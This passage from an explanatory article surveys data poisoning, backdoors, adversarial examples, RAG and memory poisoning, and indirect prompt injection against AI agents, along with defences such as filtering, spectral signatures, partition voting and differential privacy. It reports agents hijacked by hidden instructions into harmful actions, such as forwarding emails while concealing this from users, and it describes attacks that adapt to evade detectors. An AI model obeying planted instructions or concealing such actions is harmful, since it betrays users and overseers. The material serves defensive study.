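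The same test produced clearer results for older material. The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. It could not have learned from the archived copies of some Chinese propaganda sites, which were empty because the sites' text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Propaganda from a blocked domain can also enter a training set through other sites. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda pages.

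In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that propaganda changes what a model learns. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then pretrained Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

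In that experiment the model was trained on the propaganda last and in concentrated form, so 6,400 documents scattered through ordinary pretraining data might have much less effect. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English, but other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to that. Governments produce most of this material for human readers, so it isn't poisoning in the strict sense, although a model learns from it in the same way.

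### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Poison Fountain began in January 2026 as a call for website owners to sabotage AI companies. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project supplies links that owners hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows them collects an almost endless stream of text and faulty code. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). The project's website states that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major American AI companies.

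Landymore reports no measured effect on a trained model or on web search. He questions whether enough sites will join and whether developers will filter the material out. The 250-document result is little help to the project, because faulty code without a rare trigger competes with all the correct code in the training data.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that another group of protesters, a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers, got a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo.

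Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, is for artists who want to protect their pictures from AI companies. It changes an image so slightly that people barely notice, but a model that trains on it learns a false association, for example between the word "dog" and the features of a cat. The idea resembles feature collision. In laboratory experiments where they controlled the training data, Nightshade's developers used fewer than 100 altered images to corrupt how Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, responded to a chosen prompt. These results do not establish that the pictures artists have posted online have damaged a commercial generator.

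### Poisoning as protest

Defenders of such protests point out that AI companies copied writing and art from the web without asking, which many critics consider unethical and illegal. They add that artists who alter their own pictures mislead only a program that takes them, and that companies have a reason to ask permission and pay if bad data make scraping expensive. Poison Fountain's organisers go further and argue that damaging machine intelligence is self-defence because it threatens humanity.

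The main objection to poisoning campaigns is that they may harm people other than their targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that large AI companies clean their data, while systems for hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. DFRLab also expects smaller developers to filter their data less rigorously. A campaign against the largest companies could therefore do the most damage to their smaller competitors and to patients.

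Protesters who poison text on the web also risk misleading the people who read it. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed almost all of the gibberish but left about two thirds of the plausible claims, so the text most likely to get into a model is also the text most likely to mislead a reader. This concern applies strongly to invented news and medical advice, but hardly at all to Nightshade, which leaves a picture looking the same to people.

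Site owners can instead block crawlers, which deceives nobody but changes the mix of pages left in the crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tracked state-funded and state-run media in English web crawls. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, blocking crawlers. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025, so the change probably matters most on subjects that few other sites cover.

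## Manipulated inputs to a system already in use

An attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model, such as a photograph, an email or a web page that a chatbot reads while composing an answer. The attack takes effect immediately and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas text planted for a crawler has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

### Adversarial examples

The spam message padded with "meeting" and "agenda" was an adversarial example. Researchers who work on images usually limit how far the attacker may change the input. Let x be the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

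- maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with no feature of x changing by more than r.

The features of an image are the brightness values of its pixels, and r is small enough that people hardly notice the change. This problem is much easier than choosing poisoned training data, because θ is fixed and the attacker doesn't have to work out how the data would change θ.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 1,000 features, each between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who can change each feature by at most r = 0.01 lowers the score by subtracting 0.01 from every feature with a positive weight and adding 0.01 to every feature with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 1. An image's score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, its probability of belonging to the positive class falls from 0.62 to 0.38, and the predicted class changes. The largest possible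 shift is r times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it can grow with the number of features even when r stays the same.

A neural network responds almost linearly to small changes in its input. An attacker who knows the parameters can therefore calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, change them all slightly, and repeat until the changes reach the limit r.

Some attacks also work on physical objects. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, and an older Tesla camera system read the limit as 50 mph higher than it was. The sticker in the BadNets experiments looks similar, but someone had trained that network to respond to it, whereas the Tesla system's weakness came from ordinary training.

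Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, objected that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply remove the sign. Slight rotations and changes in lighting make many adversarial images fail, although one team 3D-printed a turtle that Google's classifier classified as a rifle from every angle. Frosst's objection is weaker for spam and malware, where the attacker writes the whole input and can test many versions.

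### Blur, noise and the worst case

Blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression can also degrade photographs without an attacker. Researchers measure resistance to such natural corruption as an average. ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's 2019 benchmark, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and averages the errors. Adversarial robustness is instead the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change within the limit. Nobody can search every possible change to a large network's input, so testers use the strongest attacks they have, and a better attack may later lower the score.

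The linear classifier shows that the two measures can differ widely, so a classifier can pass a demanding noise test and still fail against an attacker. If noise moves each feature up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The attacker's changes are the same size but shift the score by 1. To have the same typical effect, random noise would have to move each feature by about 0.32, which anyone would notice.

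A model that withstands an attacker's small changes can still fail on natural corruption. Suppose fog raises every feature by 0.2, and 520 of the weights are positive and 480 negative, so the score rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8. The fog changes each feature by 20 times the attacker's limit of 0.01, so a guarantee for changes up to that limit doesn't cover it. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues found that training against adversarial examples made image classifiers more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

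### Adversarial training

The best-known defence, adversarial training, looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss, max L(θ, x + δ, y), over the training set. Each training step attacks the current model and then adjusts θ to make the model classify the altered images correctly. A ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network for each ordinary one, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

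Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data too. Suppose each of the 1,000 features leans towards the right answer by only 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With weights of 0.1, the average score is 0.5 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the classifier is right about 94% of the time. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.01 towards the wrong answer lowers the average to −0.5, and accuracy drops to about 6%. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore such features, which protects it but discards evidence that was useful on clean images.

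RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the leading entry in 2024 correctly classified about 94% of clean images and 74% of attacked ones. Ordinary classifiers get about 99% of clean images right and close to none of the attacked ones.

### Poisoned retrieval collections

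Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever turns the question and every stored text into lists of numbers. It picks the few texts whose lists are most similar to the question's and adds them to the model's input.

An attacker who can add texts to the collection, for instance by editing a wiki, can change the answers without altering the model. The retriever must select each planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five such texts per target question to a collection of 2,681,468. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, although the attacker could neither read the collection nor query the retriever or the language model. Paraphrasing and perplexity filtering did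 not stop the attack.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the model receives only the texts the retriever selects, and planted texts can make up most of those. As with a rare trigger in training data, the attack depends on the poisoned share of the relevant material. Questions that few other documents address are therefore the easiest targets. The 97% figure comes from models of the GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 generation, and newer ones may be better at detecting conflicts between their sources.

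### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted document can also contain a command instead of a false claim. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a language model will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages.

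The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside text reach the model as one stream of language. No reliable mechanism marks which parts are only data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that defences for systems that only produce answers don't carry over cleanly to systems that fetch outside data and act on it.

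Such instructions are already on the web, though they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl and found 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources raised the total to about 15,300. Many were defensive, with around 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 meant to expose bots. Around 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Site operators had placed about 80% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites.

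Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions. The models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time when given plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a comment or a heading from a request.

### How often injections succeed

Attacks adapted to their target work much better than these fixed texts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues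 treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. More persistent attackers have since exceeded those rates.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used 16 cooperating AI agents as the attacker. The agents tried to make a model perform an unrelated but harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Because the actions were harmless, a model could not resist the attack just by recognising a dangerous action. The Gemini models ran without Google's outer defences, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

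In late 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models after 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Anthropic used another Gray Swan tool, a trained attacker called Shade, to test Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios.

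| Test | Model | Tries per scenario | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Varied | 0.5% of tries |
| Competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Varied | 8.5% of tries |
| Tracker (iAfrica) | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% |
| Agent swarm (Kurakin and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 | 34% of scenarios |
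| Agent swarm | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Up to 320 | 99% of scenarios |
| Stronger version of Shade (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 95% of scenarios |

The attack success rate for the same system can be very different when measured per attempt rather than per scenario. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. An older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 but never succeeded in nine of the 40 scenarios.

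Results also depend on the attacker's skill. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario when the attacking agents ran on older Gemini models, but in only 87% of scenarios when they ran on Argon itself. Comparisons between developers are even less certain, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about them because Shade learned its attacks against Claude models.

Anthropic's result also shows how one safeguard can interfere with another. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, and every success was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter against cybersecurity misuse had diverted about 64% of requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, since the filter could have diverted the requests with the most dangerous-looking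 attacks.

Injection attacks can make an agent worse at the user's task even when their success rate is low. According to *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker in only 8.4% of runs, but its score on the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present.

### Defences against injection

Developers have also applied adversarial training to language models. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections, teaching it to ignore them and carry out the user's request. Attacks then succeeded less often, and Gemini performed nearly as well on standard tasks. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition.

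Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a case in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Another defence inspects outside text before the agent acts on it. Anthropic's detectors reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Kurakin and colleagues note that in 2025 adaptive attacks raised success rates against twelve published defences from nearly zero to over 90%.

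A further layer checks the agent's actions. Anthropic combines its detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, so an attack has to get past both. In a test of web browsing, injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without these protections and in none with them. However, testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well the protections would work against an attacker who had studied them. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that engineers can't solve injection once and then move on.

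### False entries in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task. If an agent reads a malicious page and saves a false note, the note can affect its work long after the page has disappeared. For example, a page could cause a purchasing agent to record that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent might then pay the wrong account weeks later, when nothing in that day's input looks suspicious.

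If an agent searches its notes by similarity, an attack that plants a false note must meet the same two conditions as in PoisonedRAG. The agent must retrieve the note, and the note must change what the agent does. Most of the injection rates above don't measure this risk. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both judged only the agent's next turn, so they would not have counted an attack that took effect in a later session.

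Memory poisoning persists, like data poisoning, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Deleting the false note removes the cause unless the agent has already copied it into other notes or acted on it. The owner can delete the note only if the system records where each note came from.

### When an input becomes training data

Suppose a company puts up a web page with the false claim that a rival's pills are dangerous, and a chatbot finds the page through search and repeats the claim. This isn't data poisoning, because nobody has trained a model on the page. If a developer later trains a model on a crawl that includes the page, the training data are corrupt. The corruption is also poisoning if the company meant the page to influence future models as well as search results, but not if it was thinking only of search.

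An investigator who doesn't know the intention can still switch off search and memory and ask the question again to test whether the model has learned the claim. If the claim disappears, the page was probably only an input, and removing it from the search results should be enough. If the claim remains, the model has probably learned it, though perhaps from another source.

A hidden instruction that works on a model when it appears in the input may have almost no effect when it appears in the training data. Pretraining on a page with a planted command mainly teaches a model that such commands appear on web pages. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments, and text extraction discards much of that material. A false claim in an ordinary paragraph can affect a model both as input and as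 training data.

The boundary is harder to draw for the spam filter, because its provider keeps retraining it on new mail. A message padded with "meeting" and "agenda" is an adversarial example when it arrives. If the user ignores it and the provider counts unreported mail as wanted, the next training run lowers the weights of the message's other words. If the user reports it, "meeting" and "agenda" become signs of spam, as common words did in the 2004 experiments. In both cases the spammer has altered the training data, perhaps without meaning to.

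Some attacks need both stages. An attacker could plant the punctuation-mark backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, then put those marks on a web page for the agent to read. The page would contain no false claims or instructions, so a detector that looks for injected commands would have little to find.

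## Cleaning training data and training with guarantees

The punctuation marks on that page would have no effect if the developer had removed the poisoned documents before training. To find them, a filter has to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to make poison that doesn't fit it. Other defences leave the poison in place and limit how much a given number of examples can change the model, in some cases with a mathematical proof of the limit.

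### Quality filters and deduplication

Developers of language models already discard most of the text they collect, using deduplication and filters for language and quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that an English-language filter kept 28.2% of the tokens in a large pool of web text. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset whose makers also applied deduplication and a quality classifier, contains only 2.1% of the pool's tokens. Such filters remove some poison by accident, including most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted, but they let through a fluent false claim as easily as a true one.

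Exact deduplication computes a hash of every item and deletes items with matching hashes, so it catches only an attacker who repeats the same item. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested it on a collection of images and text that a model searches, not on training data. Deduplication greatly weakened an attack that used identical images but had no effect on one that used a different image each time. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) describes finding passages with the same meaning but different wording as an open problem. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that an attacker who knows the deduplication rule can also use it to get chosen clean examples deleted.

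Poisoned texts may all contain the same trigger even if they otherwise differ. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) uses this repetition to find backdoors. It searches the training data for words and phrases that recur unusually often, then inserts each one into other examples. If a phrase reliably switches the trained model to the attacker's answer, the method deletes every example containing that phrase and retrains the model. This search would miss a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic.

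### Outliers and wrong labels

Outlier filters delete examples that lie far from the rest of their class. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these filters fail when attackers place poisoned points close together or design them to resemble clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that common filters stopped many older attacks whose designers had not considered defences, but attacks designed to pass the filters raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. Filters also did little better than guessing at detecting the gradient-matching poison of Geiping and colleagues, which is distributed much like clean data.

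Other tools look for wrong labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) presents the best known of these, which assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. The tool trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags examples for which the model confidently predicts a label other than the given one.

The Veltrine spammer's false labels violate this assumption because they are all on one kind of message, so a model trained on some of them will predict the rest. Looking for wrong labels also won't find clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

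Confident learning also misses many accidental errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document pages, reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. Confident learning put the share at 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the labels the reviewers identified. It can also flag correct labels. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that human annotators agreed completely about more than 30% of the images the method marked as errors.

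### Spectral signatures

A network trained on backdoored images learns to respond strongly to the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the false label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this response to find the poison:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, run every training image through the network and record its representation, the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces.
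3. Subtract the class's average representation from each of these lists.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Steps 3 to 6 adapt the filtering used in robust mean estimation. They do not work on raw pixels, which vary too much for a small trigger to stand out.

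Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In one test, they added 250 aeroplane images, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". When test images of aeroplanes had the same altered pixel, the network classified 74% of them as birds. Steps 5 and 6 removed all but 57 of the poisoned images, and the rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most of their other tests, fewer than ten poisoned images remained.

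The method assumes that poisoned and clean images form separate groups. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate them if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group and ε is the fraction of images that are poisoned. For ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and for ε = 1% about 24σ. If ε were 0.00016%, the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model in the 250-document study, the proof would require them to be more than 1,900σ apart. The method may work with less separation, but the proof does not cover that case.

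Poison that resembles the target class does not form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran the method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search specified in advance. The method flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them were poisoned. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that attackers who know about this family of filters can largely prevent the separation while keeping the backdoor effective. Researchers have continued to work on the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

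### Data attribution

A developer who has seen a model misbehave can work backwards and look for the training examples responsible. The most direct way is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example is usually infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Deleting an example z from n training examples changes the loss on a chosen output by about:

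(1/n) × g_t · H⁻¹g_z

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss on that output, g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. A large positive value means that deleting z would make the output less likely.

This approach assumes that individual poisoned examples have a large effect on the bad output. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) says unsafe training examples should have this effect, but that calculating it takes a lot of compute for large models. The approach probably works poorly against Phantom Transfer, because each poisoned answer has so little effect. The developer also needs an example of the bad output. For a backdoor, that means knowing the trigger or having a record of an incident in which it appeared.

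The estimates can also be wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that the estimates tend to understate the effect of deleting examples when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. Some poison escapes detection for this reason, though a corrected formula catches it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

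*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on data with a known effect. The paper added training examples with a certain property and confirmed that a model trained without them did not learn it. The examples the method ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property. Data attribution can therefore narrow the search for poisoned examples, but deleting the highest-ranked examples may leave much of the poison in place.

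### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the result. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one without looking for poison at all:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
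3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting an example does not move the others to a different part. The inserted example can therefore affect only one model and change only one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models classify a road sign, with 600 votes for "stop", 350 for "speed limit" and 50 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit" and reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore withstands about 125 poisoned examples, at which point each sign has 475 votes and a tie-breaking rule decides. To guarantee that it withstands 250, the number of documents in the gibberish experiments, the lead would have to be more than 500, which requires more than 500 models even if they all agree.

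If the attacker alters existing examples, the same lead withstands only about 62 alterations. An altered example can have a new hash, so it may move from one part to another and change two votes. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

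Using more models allows larger leads but leaves less data to train each one. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs. The number withstood is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. The training times assume that one graphics processor trains the models in turn.

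| Dataset | Models | Number withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | – | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5.0 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |

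Photographs are harder than digits to learn from a few dozen examples. With 250 models, each is trained on only about 200 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues' ordinary networks were about 92% accurate on this dataset, so even the weak guarantee of nine images lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general features from all the images, and only the labels need to be split among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models withstood 392 changed labels with 89% accuracy. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improve on this kind of guarantee by calculating how many labels must be changed to alter each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. In some cases, 10 models then withstood up to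 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 did. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

There may be little room for a fundamentally better method than splitting and voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method trained on N examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The paper argues that if this is true, splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the models learn as efficiently as possible. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

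Other certified methods train many models on random subsets of the data, often with noise added. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, derive guarantees against attackers who are limited in how many training examples they alter, how much they alter each one, and how much they change the input when the model is used. The attacker can replace training examples but cannot add or delete any.

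### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. It requires enough randomness in training that one record has little effect on the result. For any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of producing a model with any given property may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) prove in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this also limits a poisoner. An attacker who changes k examples can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kb). Suppose that b is 0.1 and that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a filter that lets a fraudster's email through. Ten poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, and 23 can raise it to at most 10%. With 47, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee.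 To hold the chance to 2.7% against 250 poisoned examples, b would have to be 0.004.

Many practical methods meet only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant to the permitted probability. Ma and colleagues show that under this definition, a finite number of poisoned examples might let the attacker succeed completely. But the attacks in their experiments did less damage than the theory allows.

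The usual method for differentially private training, DP-SGD, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length and then adds random noise. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this can weaken the effect of poisoned examples whose gradients are unusually large or point in unusual directions. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work that found some protection against certain attacks but little against backdoors. When Geiping and colleagues added enough noise to reduce their attack's success rate below 15%, the network lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

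*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DP-SGD with noise added when the model is used to certify models against backdoors. Calculating the guarantee requires training many models, and the experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Private training alone works at a larger scale. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained privately from the start of pretraining. But a privacy guarantee for single examples can be useless against a group. If an outcome has a 1% chance without poisoning, the guarantee's upper limit on its chance with five poisoned examples is above 100%, even with b = 1.

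### Guarantees for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so changing one token can alter everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* extends partition voting to text by having all the models vote on each token before any model continues. It can certify either that poisoned data cannot change an answer or, more narrowly, that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer. The narrower guarantee is often more useful, because many changes of wording are harmless.

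In the largest test, the researchers split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median choice withstood 249 poisoned examples, almost the maximum possible with 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only changes caused by poisoning, so a certified choice can still be wrong.

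Training and setting up the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last three layers, answering was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median to 163.

Guarantees for free text were much weaker. In a test with 20 models trained on human preferences, ordinary voting certified an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example and less than one token against nine. Voting worked better in practice than guaranteed. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, it reduced the attack's success rate in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

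All these models started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantees cover only the later training data. A backdoor planted in pretraining could make every model cast the same wrong vote. To certify pretraining against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need more than 500 separately pretrained models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens from the largest run of the 250-document study among 500 models would leave each with 520 million, enough to train only a 26-million-parameter model by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues recommend giving anonymous web text less weight in pretraining, but since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to monitor what a deployed agent does.

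### Rare but correct data

The main objection to filtering is that it removes correct but unusual data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters meant to remove harmful text and found that those based on rules and classifiers deleted mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. *FineVision* (2025) cites evidence that keeping only English image captions raises models' scores on Western-centred tests but makes the models worse for underrepresented groups. Such losses are also hard to check for. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026), a filter for a construction robot's training data rejected one group of human poses more often than others, but the labels used to check the rejected images were unreliable.

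Defenders of filtering can reply that the loss of accuracy is often small. In the CIFAR-10 test with 250 poisoned images, the spectral method as written deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Yet accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93% throughout the tests. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to see whether the variety within it would hide the poison, and the method still removed all of it.

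This reply is weaker for rare data, because cats and dogs each made up half of the merged class. If a filter deleted every training example of an animal that made up 1% of the test images, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

Partition voting deletes no data, but it has a similar drawback. If a correct fact appears in only 100 training examples, at most 100 of 1,000 models can learn it from those examples, and the other models may outvote them. A guarantee that 125 poisoned examples cannot change an answer also prevents 125 correct examples from changing it. A certified defence can avoid this only if it has some other way to tell correct examples from poisoned ones, such as a trusted source or a human reviewer.

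## Testing a finished model for backdoors

Filtering and partition voting need the training data, which people who download a finished model rarely have. Suppose a hospital auditor must decide whether to approve a language model from a public repository. The auditor has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy to compare it with.

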